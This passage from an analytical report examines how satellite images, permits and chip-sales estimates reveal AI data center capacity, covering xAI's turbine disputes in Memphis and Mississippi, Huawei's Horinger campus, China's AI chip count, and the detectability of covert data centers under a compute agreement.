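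Older images may also help test the claimed 100 megawatts. Krawec suggests that the floor of a half-built hall can show how many rows of computer racks the owner plans to install. Once the roof is on, an analyst can see the floor only in archived images.

Late openings are common in the United States too. In April 2026 the Financial Times analyzed SynMax's satellite images and found that nearly 40 percent of American data center projects due that year risked delay. This was a forecast, and some of those projects may have caught up. But it fits with Epoch AI's first five gigawatt forecasts, which were all too early. A public image of a half-built hall can correct such overestimates of a rival's progress without anyone enforcing a rule.

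### Turbines in Memphis

xAI started running Colossus in mid-2024, partly on gas turbines it had installed at the site. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, and Memphis already had more smog than federal standards allow.

Krawec writes that the county offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, that aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025, and that the excess was a clear violation. The county's records contradict the claim about the 2024 permit offer. On August 1, 2024, a county attorney told a records requester that the Shelby County Health Department had no construction or operating applications for the address. Pearson, Adams, Cupples and colleagues (2024) quoted this answer and asked the department to act in *xAI’s Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter from local groups and their lawyers.

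They had counted at least 18 turbines in satellite images from a Planet subscription. Krawec credits aerial photography with discovering the unpermitted turbines, but this letter came seven months before the flight. The letter's estimate of power was weaker, because the images showed how many turbines there were but not which model. It relied on a press report and put the 14 smaller turbines at 2.5 megawatts each. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned digest of the case records, identifies them as 5.2-megawatt Caterpillar units.

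The county didn't dispute that the turbines lacked permits. The Daily Memphian's *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines* reported the county's view that temporary turbines didn't need them. Someone close to xAI told the newspaper that the company could run the turbines "by right for 364 days".

This argument relied on an exemption for "nonroad engines", which covers some portable engines that stay at a site for less than a year. Pearson and colleagues replied that the exemption excludes any engine subject to federal emission standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, even if they sit on trailers. The four largest turbines in Memphis each burned about 155 million an hour.

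On March 31, 2025, a photographer flew over the site for the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented the campaigners, and photographed 35 turbines. Thermal images the center released in April showed that more than 30 were running, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. By then xAI had applied for a permit for 15 permanent turbines.

xAI had no air permit for any turbine in Memphis until July 2, 2025, and the number 15 came from a pending application. All 35 turbines were illegal if the campaigners were right about the law, but if the county was right, the temporary ones were legal regardless of number. Neither reading supports the common claim that xAI had permission for 15 turbines and installed 20 too many.

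### What the permit changed

The county's July 2 permit covers 15 turbines and expires on January 2, 2027. Tri-State Defender reported that the turbines were to have equipment that removes much of the nitrogen oxides. The permit did not cover the temporary turbines still on the site. The county decided separately that temporary turbines of any size were exempt.

Turbine counts from that week differ. Belanger (2025), in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, reported 24 on the site. The campaigners said in their appeal that at least 22 were operating, and a table in the case digest adds up to 26. These differences didn't affect the dispute, because the parties disagreed about whether temporary turbines counted at all, but they would matter under a strict numerical cap.

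The NAACP, a national civil rights organization, and the local group Young, Gifted & Green appealed the permit that July. After a seven-hour hearing on December 15, the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6 to 1, Tri-State Defender reported. According to the case digest, the board accepted xAI's statement that the unpermitted turbines were gone and declined to rule on whether they had needed permits.

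An image from October 19, 2025, shows 12 turbines. Krawec concludes that xAI was complying with its permit and had responded to complaints. The image supports the claim about the permit only on the number of turbines. The permit also limits emissions, which a photograph can't show.

The complaints probably had some effect, but grid power gave xAI another reason to remove turbines. The local utility announced in May 2025 that the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid and would probably get another 150 that fall. Krawec had guessed the second figure from the size of a new substation in the images. Memphis Flyer reported that the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, had said some temporary turbines would be removed once the project was fully operational. An image of an empty turbine pad can't show whether the owner応 gave in to pressure or got a better power supply.

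### The turbines across the state line

While the number of turbines in Memphis was falling, xAI was installing others just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data center, Colossus 2. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that the company began running 18 there in the summer of 2025. The October image showed 12 turbines in Memphis, so xAI probably had about 30 across the two sites, not far below the spring total, though an analyst who checked only the Memphis permit would have seen the company coming into compliance.

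xAI had official approval for this. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would need no permits, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* gives the campaigners' description of these "mobile" machines: over 200,000 pounds each and 100 feet long. At that length, each would span about 100 pixels in a 30-centimeter satellite image and 3 in a free Sentinel-2 image.

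On January 15, 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule requiring permits for large gas turbines, even portable ones. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and found unpermitted turbines running. In March, Mississippi approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines.

The NAACP (2026) alleged in its April 14 complaint that xAI had installed 27 turbines at Southaven without an air permit between August and December 2025. It sued under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens sue polluters. In May, the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the pollution after six more turbines appeared, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*. By June, Route Fifty put the total at 57.

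On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case against xAI, with a supporting statement from the Pentagon. Mississippi's governor wrote to the court about "vital state and national interests". xAI told an appeals court that the military relies on the company's AI model, Grok, for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). Judge Debra M. Brown refused the Justice Department's request on October 19. Days later, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that the department could end the suit.

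On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. Brown found that the NAACP could sue and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that its view did not bind the court. The ruling lets the case continue without deciding whether xAI broke the law, although The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* says it found a likely violation.

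### When an image has consequences

In the motion that Brown rejected, xAI argued about the meaning of "mobile source", the NAACP's right to sue and the constitutionality of citizen suits. It could make all of these arguments without denying that the turbines existed. The pictures had largely settled the facts, and the parties were now arguing about the law.

An image could lead to consequences only if there was a public rule to check it against, a party with standing to complain and an authority able to act. The table compares the three sites with the current situation between the United States and China.

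| | Public rule | Who could complain | Who could act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ajman | none, only Khazna's own schedule | customers, if their contracts allowed it | probably nobody outside those contracts |
| Memphis | air permit law, which the county read narrowly | local groups and the NAACP | the county, which sided with xAI |
| Southaven | the same federal law and, from January 2026, a clearer rule | the NAACP | a federal court |
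| United States and China | none on AI data centers | either government | each government, by retaliating |

Even with all three in place, the response in Southaven was slow. Twenty-six months passed between the first letter about Memphis and Brown's October ruling. In that time xAI built Colossus 2, now the largest site on Epoch AI's map.

The fines are also small for a company of this size. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. At Epoch AI's standard figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, so the maximum annual fine for one violation would be roughly 0.1 percent of the cost. An order to switch off the turbines would be a much stronger deterrent.

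No agreement between the United States and China limits AI data centers, so satellite images of a new campus in Texas or Inner Mongolia can't reveal a violation. The two governments could write a rule, but xAI's turbines suggest how it might fail. An exemption for "temporary" or "mobile" equipment would encourage companies to put equipment on trailers. A limit for each site would let a company comply in one town while it built in the next. A smaller lesson from Ajman is that a duty to declare a building "complete" would need a definition that analysts can check from above, such as a closed roof.

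Standing would be less of a problem for a state that has signed an agreement than it was for the NAACP, which spent months defending its right to sue. A signatory can normally object when another party breaks the agreement. Outside researchers would not have that right, but they could publish the image and leave the complaint to a government.

The authority is the hardest part to reproduce between states. It is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving an international court the power to switch off its data centers. Each side would instead have to threaten to drop its own restraint, as in the two-state game.

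Each government would also have to enforce the agreement against its own companies. Chinese officials who followed the Southaven case would have good reason to doubt that Washington would, since the Justice Department tried to stop a pollution suit partly on military grounds, and a limit on computing would affect military interests much more directly. The judge's ruling against the government might reassure them a little. Washington could expect less from Chinese courts, and a private group in China would find it far harder to photograph a data center from the air, publish the pictures and sue the owner.

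## Huawei's Horinger data center and the count of chips in China

In September 2026, only three of the 86 sites on Epoch AI's map were in China, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online visualization of the same data. Analysts learned a lot about the Abilene and Memphis sites from permits, but permits for Chinese sites are rarely online. For those sites, analysts have to rely more on satellite images, local news and estimates of chip sales.

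Analysts can measure sites one at a time, or they can estimate how many AI chips China has and subtract the ones they can locate. Four Chinese sites that Epoch AI has examined hold only roughly a sixth of the computing capacity that seems to be in the country.

### Four buildings in Inner Mongolia

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus in Horinger New Area, a development zone in Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI published a study of the campus on November 6, 2026, and Cottier and Bye (2026) condensed it a few days later in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

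Builders cleared villages for three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the cooling equipment on the roofs differs. In an image from August 18, 2026, two buildings in the south zone have many cooling towers and chillers. One in the north zone has three towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbor has no visible cooling. AI servers tend to draw more than ten times the industry average power for the same space and so need more cooling, which is why Cottier and Bye excluded the north zone. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the south and two in the west.

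They then looked for signs that each building was running. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, the tower fans have colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color, while a fan that is switched off looks sharp.

The table follows the timeline in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last two columns give what each building adds to the site.

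| Building | Main evidence | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (west) | fans turning, later vapor | by June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 4 (south) | fans turning, parked cars | by May 2026 | 45 MW | 22,000 |
| 5 (south) | fans turning | by August 2026 | 83 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 (west) | local completion notice | December 2026 (estimate) | 46 MW | 23,000 |
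| 6 (south) | under construction | February 2028 (estimate) | 135 MW | 37,000 |

For Building 2, a local announcement provided some of the information that a permit would provide in the United States. It reported a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23. Because the August image showed little construction activity, Epoch AI took the filing to mean that the structure was finished, and allowed three more months for installing servers.

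The cooling model gives 286 megawatts of IT power for the four complete buildings, but their rows in the table add up to 216 because Epoch AI reduced each building's capacity to about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across Horinger New Area. This is probably one of the weaker steps, since the figure describes a whole district and Huawei's halls may be fuller or emptier. The site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents if the three running buildings were full and about 53,000 if they were half full, compared with the published 81,000.

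Cottier and Bye inferred the chips in each building from Huawei's sales four months before it opened, much as Epoch AI does for other sites. They estimate that the three operating buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. They rate a 910C at 0.76 of an H100, based on Huawei's disclosures. Their 90 percent interval for the site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Their main conclusion still holds. They put Horinger at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent. Even at the top of the interval, Horinger's share would be less than a tenth.

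The comparison is different for electric power, where Horinger has about 14 percent of Colossus 2's IT power. Sites within China can also have similar power but very different computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates 169 megawatts for a site in Hebei province, almost exactly as much as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100-equivalents. The computing figure is low because the site appears to use the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to satisfy American export rules.

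The largest site is also a poor guide to a country's total, because one country may spread its chips over more buildings than another. Chip production is better evidence of the national gap. The main limit on Huawei's production is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, down from 73 times in 2026, and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these put Huawei's output of computing power at about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only 11 percent.

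### Plans and buildings in Ulanqab

Ulanqab, a city less than two hours from Beijing by train, is growing faster than Horinger and gets more publicity. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reported in August that China's largest AI computing park had been "completed and put into operation" there. The park, called Galaxy, belongs to the wind turbine maker Envision, which put the campus's planned capacity at 2 gigawatts.

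*We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) describes a tour of the campus for SemiAnalysis in September. Envision had delivered a first phase of 120 megawatts, and the rest was still under construction. The article puts the planned IT capacity at up to 800 megawatts, with completion expected by the end of 2027. The two plans may cover different things, since Envision intends to build 3 gigawatts across Inner Mongolia. But a reader who combined "completed" with "2 gigawatts" would have overestimated the working capacity by a factor of about 17.

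| Site | Planned or projected | Built by fall 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Envision Galaxy, Ulanqab | 800 MW to 2 GW | 120 MW |
| VNET, Ulanqab | 700 MW | 221 MW |
| Huawei Horinger | 351 MW | 170 MW in operation |

The VNET figures come from Epoch AI, which puts the site at 123,000 H100-equivalents and expects 388,000 once nine buildings are running in late 2027 or early 2028. The first five buildings took about a year each from land clearing to operation. The next four seem likely to take about two years, because builders cleared the land in late 2024 and had not finished the structures by mid-2026. Analysts can use images taken over several years to correct a schedule even if the owner never announces a delay.

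The AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's Building 6 implies that a 950DT has about half the computing capacity of an H100. At that rate, DeepSeek's cluster would have nearly the same computing capacity as Horinger has today with 113,000 chips. TechNode's report relies on people familiar with the plan, which could easily slip because Huawei is only starting to produce the chips.

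A Bloomberg News investigation in July 2025 also relied mainly on plans. Investment approvals, tender documents and company filings showed that operators intended to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen desert data centers in western China, with most of the chips at one compound in Xinjiang. Tenders can specify the chip model, which satellite images don't show. But an operator may never get the chips it asks for, and a finished building shows only that it has space for them.

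Electricity use is harder to exaggerate than planned capacity. The local statistics bureau reported that internet data services in Ulanqab consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85 percent from a year earlier, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is an average of 0.92 gigawatts over the 181 days. So Ulanqab is already a very large computing center, though its average power use is only a small fraction of the 25 gigawatts that companies have announced for Inner Mongolia.

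Much of that power probably goes to ordinary servers. In the Global Times article *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*, Zhang (2026) reports 720,000 server racks in the city's main industrial zone, 460,000 of them in operation. Dividing the electricity by the racks in use gives 2 kilowatts per rack, while a rack of recent AI servers can draw over 100. Chinese statistics usually count "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts, so the two official figures are consistent, but we can learn little about AI from them.

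Official totals for computing capacity are more relevant but ambiguous. According to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second. An H100 performs about 0.99 petaflops with 16-bit numbers and 1.98 with 8-bit ones, so the total is equivalent to about 367,000 H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations and 183,000 if they counted 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger and the VNET site add up to the equivalent of about 204,000 H100s, which is more than the 8-bit total for the entire region. The 16-bit reading is therefore more plausible, and it would mean the two sites hold a little over half of the region's computing capacity.

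### How many chips China has

A list of sites gives a national total only if it is complete, and outsiders disagree about how many data centers China has. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is over 24 gigawatts at more than 1,000 facilities, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States, but most of the Chinese facilities were not built for AI. ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the Chinese capacity. It rents nearly all of that space and does not publish an annual report like those of American public companies.

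*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, avoids this problem by counting chips instead of buildings. It adds up four categories of chips.

| How China gets the chips | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
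| Renting chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI had estimated worldwide.

The range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. This would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, and a 90 percent range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million is more reasonable.

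A companion article started from the computing needed to train and serve China's AI models and also reached about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is encouraging, but with errors this large it is partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident only to within an order of magnitude.

Legal purchases are the most certain part of the count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report revenue. Analysts estimate the number of chips sold by dividing a product's revenue by its price. This method works well for the H20, which Nvidia made only for China. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington stopped the sales in April 2025. The method works less well for the older A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, because analysts have to guess China's share.

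The 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the chip is slow at arithmetic. But it has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at serving a finished model to users. Setting a limit in H100-equivalents would therefore undercount China's capacity to run AI models, as opposed to training them.

Revenue has become less informative as legal sales have dwindled. In its fiscal 2026 annual report, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Nvidia calls itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market. The US government had licensed sales of the more powerful H200, but Nvidia had not shipped any at the time of the article. US rules required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told the country's technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

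Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the total for Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the company expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, but the number of chips this implies depends on their average price. It would be 800,000 chips at $15,000 each, or 600,000 at $20,000.

An export control case provides an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, in breach of American export controls. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. A 910B has one and a 910C has two. Epoch AI's sales estimates, as Cottier and Bye report them, are 600,000 of the 910B and 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026, which would take about 2.4 million dies. The estimates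 are therefore possible even if Chinese factories contributed few working dies. Sales twice as high would have required another large source of dies.

Customs declarations usually list a shipment's next stop, not its final user. If a trader ships servers from Taiwan to Malaysia and then on to Shenzhen, the first leg looks the same as a normal sale to Malaysia. Trade statistics also group AI servers with other computers. A sudden jump in a small country's imports can justify an investigation, but it doesn't show whether the servers went on to China or, if they stayed, whether they have a Chinese tenant.

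The first three categories, which cover chips inside China, add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. China's official totals offer a rough comparison. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* gives an official figure of 788,000 petaflops in 16-bit operations for June 2025, or about 800,000 H100s. In a comment on the ChinaTalk article, a reader cited a figure of 1,590,000 petaflops for the end of that year, from a government speech. If that figure is for 16-bit operations, it equals 1.6 million H100s, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's count but would mean that China doubled its capacity in six months. If it is for 8-bit operations, it equals 800,000 H100s, which would mean almost no growth since June. Beijing could show which reading is correct by publishing the number format.

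### Estimating what smugglers hide

Smugglers don't report sales, so analysts estimate the number of smuggled chips from the cases that come to light. The best-known estimate is from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. According to ChinaTalk, the center estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90 percent range from 17,500 to 780,000, roughly a 45-fold difference.

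ChinaTalk made a similar estimate for 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation. ChinaTalk chose a range of plausible values for each unknown, using court cases and news coverage, such as a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China illegally in a single quarter. The simulation then picked a random value for each unknown and calculated the total, repeating this 200,000 times. The median result was 312,000 H100-equivalents, and 90 percent of the results fell between 176,000 and 565,000.

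Those percentages reflect the author's assumptions, not a measured error rate like the one Epoch AI can calculate by comparing its cooling model with known sites. The same simulation gave 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. That one case raised the estimate by 30 percent, and the number of undiscovered cases is unknown.

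In May 2025, RAND wrote that even the highest estimates of smuggled chips typically ran to tens of thousands. Later estimates for a single year are several times higher. Part of the increase is probably real, because the newer B200 chip has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 and Chinese firms had more reason to smuggle after losing access to the H20.

The estimates also make the Xinjiang plans look ambitious. The tenders sought 115,000 chips, most of the number that the Center for a New American Security estimated was smuggled into all of China in 2024. If its middle estimate is about right, many of the Xinjiang operators probably didn't get the chips they wanted.

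### Chips that China uses but doesn't have

The largest of ChinaTalk's four categories is chips in other countries. A Chinese company can rent a data center in Malaysia full of Nvidia chips that it could not legally import, and use them from Beijing. ChinaTalk added up known projects in Southeast Asia, America, Europe and elsewhere, then multiplied the total by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. The biggest variable was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

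Everlyn and colleagues expect the data center capacity that big Chinese tech companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that the companies rent from Western cloud providers. Beijing's preference for using Nvidia chips abroad presumably pushes more computing overseas.

Satellite images show these buildings clearly, and Epoch AI's map includes two sites in the Johor area, but the tenants are hard to identify. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would answer. Washington would learn much more from a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, than from better images. But the results would be a private signal unless the government published them.

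ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that such delays should not prevent training and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are a bigger obstacle. The reader seems right about the delay, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data quickly with each other but not with the engineers, who can be on another continent.

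An agreement would need a rule for assigning these sites to countries. A Johor data center would add to America's total if chips were counted by the owner's nationality, and to China's if they were counted by the user's. Satellite images are better suited to counting by owner, though counting by user is closer to what each government worries about.

### The chips nobody has located

Subtracting the chips at known sites from the number believed to be in China gives the number that outsiders can't locate. For the H20 and the 910C, this can be done without converting to H100-equivalents. Globaia reproduces Epoch AI's estimate of 213,211 H20s at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, about 14 percent of those sold to China. Cottier and Bye calculate that Horinger had used 11 percent of all 910Cs by August. Other large sites surely hold some of each, but more than a million H20s and several hundred thousand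 910Cs are probably elsewhere.

The next table does the same for all chips, in millions of H100-equivalents. It starts with ChinaTalk's three domestic categories and adds 195,000 H100-equivalents for 910Cs, because ChinaTalk counted 650,000 of those chips and Epoch AI's newer estimate is 907,000. The known sites are Horinger, Zhangbei, VNET's site in Ulanqab and a Huawei data center in Wuhu. The table assumes 100,000 for Wuhu, because Cottier and Bye think it probably matches or slightly exceeds Horinger, and that all four site estimates could be off by the same proportion as Horinger's.

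| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal purchases | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Smuggled | 0.19 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 0.76 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| **All chips in China** | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| At four known sites | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| **Remainder** | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

The ranges in the bold rows assume that the errors in the other rows are independent. If every error shifted the remainder in the same direction, it could be as small as 0.8 million or as large as 3.1 million.

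The middle estimate of missing chips equals about 21 Horingers, which is more than Colossus 2 has. Most of these chips are probably in data centers smaller than Horinger, because Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or exceed it. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the missing chips would need about 3.5 gigawatts, or roughly 15 percent of the data center capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in China. Some may be in warehouses or broken. Epoch AI's map may also include Chinese sites beyond these four, which would leave fewer chips missing. The map lacks more than half of the world's AI computing, so unlocated chips are normal. The estimate doesn't show whether someone could gather enough of these chips into one secret site.

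The width of the range is a bigger problem than the remainder for an agreement that capped each country's total computing. The high and low estimates differ by 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is almost the capacity of Colossus 2. China could add that much computing and stay within the range outsiders already thought possible.

Better satellite images would do little to lower the high estimate. About 90 percent of the upward uncertainty, measured as variance, comes from smuggling. Locating more sites would reduce the rest of that uncertainty, but it would not reveal how many chips had entered China.

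### What each side can learn about the other

By November, Epoch AI's map of 99 sites included at least four in China. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that China has over a fifth of the world's data center capacity. Globaia attributes the small number of Chinese sites on the map to the limits of what open sources can verify, and warns readers not to treat the map as showing where companies are building.

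The four sites hold about 17 percent of the computing estimated to be in China, while Epoch AI estimates its worldwide coverage at 46 percent. Its coverage of the United States must be well above that, since most of its sites are there. Without permits to consult, the researchers also know less about what will be built at a site, especially before construction starts. They know about Horinger's Building 6 because its shell is already under construction. According to one report, the campus will eventually grow to 50 buildings, but Epoch AI has found nothing to confirm this.

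Chinese officials and companies do disclose some information, however. Local officials compete for investment and like to announce projects, rack counts and petaflops. The electricity figure for Ulanqab is as useful as many American permits, and Envision showed foreign analysts around a campus still under construction. Outsiders usually lack a legal document that ties a particular building to a number of generators or megawatts and carries a penalty for errors.

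Analysts in China who study American computing have an easier task. They can learn the power of each building at Abilene to within a few percent from Oracle's figures for investors. An American analyst's estimate of Horinger's computing capacity could be off by more than half in either direction. Such one-sided evidence can undermine restraint in the two-state game.

SemiAnalysis is narrowing the gap with its building-by-building model of China's data centers, which names tenants, but only paying customers can see it.

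Beijing also has a reason of its own to keep its chip counts vague, since outsiders use them to enforce American export controls. ChinaTalk wants a reliable number partly to see how well those controls are working. A Chinese operator that published which chips are in its data centers might be giving investigators a list of smuggled ones, and Huawei's sales figures help Washington decide where to tighten the rules. An agreement under which both sides declared their chips would probably have to settle what happens to any that were smuggled into China.

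## Whether a large AI data center could be hidden

Outsiders can't say where most of the AI chips in China are. If either government gathered enough chips in one secret data center, it would be the most serious kind of undetected violation of an agreement to limit AI computing. Researchers disagree about how well satellite images would reveal such a site, partly because they are answering different questions. An image may show that a site exists, but it gives weaker evidence of whether the site is running and almost none of what the computers inside are doing.

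### Why the largest sites are hard to hide

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025) uses the Abilene campus to explain why large AI data centers are hard to keep secret. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. The people who build such sites come from several organizations, and it is hard to vet every worker. The finished campus will cover 875 acres and need about as much electricity as Seattle.

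The cooling equipment is conspicuous because it is large and must stand outdoors to release heat into the air. Fans and ordinary air conditioning can't remove all the heat from tightly packed AI chips, so liquid has to carry it to these machines. Epoch AI concludes that the common comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat inapt, because an AI project of this size is much harder to keep secret.

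The argument is convincing for a gigawatt site built the way American companies build them. But nobody tried to hide Abilene, and satellites passed over Syria's disguised reactor for years before outside analysts identified it. Construction can also be much faster than the roughly two years Abilene needs. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. An analyst who bought one sharp image of a district each year could miss such a project's entire construction, which is the stage that images show best. Free 10-meter images would cover the time between purchases, but they might show only a large new roof.

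### Recognizing a known site and finding an unknown one

Heim and Pilz object that images reveal little about chips or power use, but their objection is about measuring a data center whose location is already known. The Federation of American Scientists replied by defending only broad estimates of capacity.

Power estimates for the first Colossus site, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published expected capacity was 300. Analysts can count the cooling towers but can't tell how fast the fans are turning, so they learn how much the equipment could handle but not how much electricity the site uses. Heim and Pilz seem to be right about measurement, at least where analysts have no documents to narrow the range.

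The Federation's guide also says that optical images are not well suited to identifying data centers from scratch, and that this may not be feasible even for very large ones, because the buildings can be too generic. Old images are also easier to get than new ones. The guide calls automated search "primarily conceptual at present". A program would need many example images and would have to tell data centers from other industrial buildings. Epoch AI's map isn't evidence against any of this, since its researchers usually start with a company announcement and a county.

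Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) are more optimistic in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. Their evidence is a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

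They acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that four small sites are too few to establish the size below which detection fails. Intelligence agencies or more persistent researchers may find smaller data centers. But a method that does well on a sample of data centers may still do poorly when searching a whole country, where nearly every building isn't a data center.

### Nine real finds among 209 suspects

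Suppose a country has 10,000 industrial buildings, 10 of which are covert data centers. A method for searching satellite images flags 90 percent of the covert data centers and 2 percent of the other buildings. It therefore flags 9 covert data centers and about 200 other buildings, so only about 4 percent of the flagged buildings are covert data centers.

A researcher who published all 209 locations would be wrong about 200 of them. Nuclear analysts have made such mistakes with far fewer candidates. Shared privately, though, the list would be very useful to inspectors because it would narrow their search from 10,000 buildings to 209. The next table assumes an agreement that lets them visit 20 flagged buildings a year, chosen at random.

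| Covert sites | False alarm rate | Buildings flagged | Chance that 20 visits find a covert site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2% | 209 | about 60% |
| 1 | 2% | about 201 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 29 | nearly 100% |
| 1 | 0.2% | about 21 | 86% |

A single large secret site is probably the more realistic worry, and it is much harder to find than one of ten. Making the search sensitive enough to flag every covert site would raise the chance in the second row only from 9 to 10 percent, while cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to 86 percent.

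A second look at each suspected site would probably repeat some of the first look's errors, because a bitcoin mine resembles an AI data center in every image. American energy officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. If the errors in the two looks were independent and the error rates were the same, the second look would remove many false alarms, leaving about 8 real sites and 4 innocent ones. A requirement to declare every large data center and mine would probably help more than a second set of images, because analysts could remove the declared sites from the list of suspects and inspectors could check how those sites are used.

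Inspections can also make a low detection rate enough to deter violations. In the two-state game, a 15 percent chance of catching a violation could not sustain cooperation when false alarms occurred in 10 percent of years. If inspectors settle every suspicion correctly, the false alarm rate is zero and the condition for restraint becomes *d* ≥ 1 / (1 + 2*q*). A 9 percent chance of detection then deters any state with a discount factor above about 0.85. This assumes the suspected state lets the inspectors in.

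### Whether a site is running

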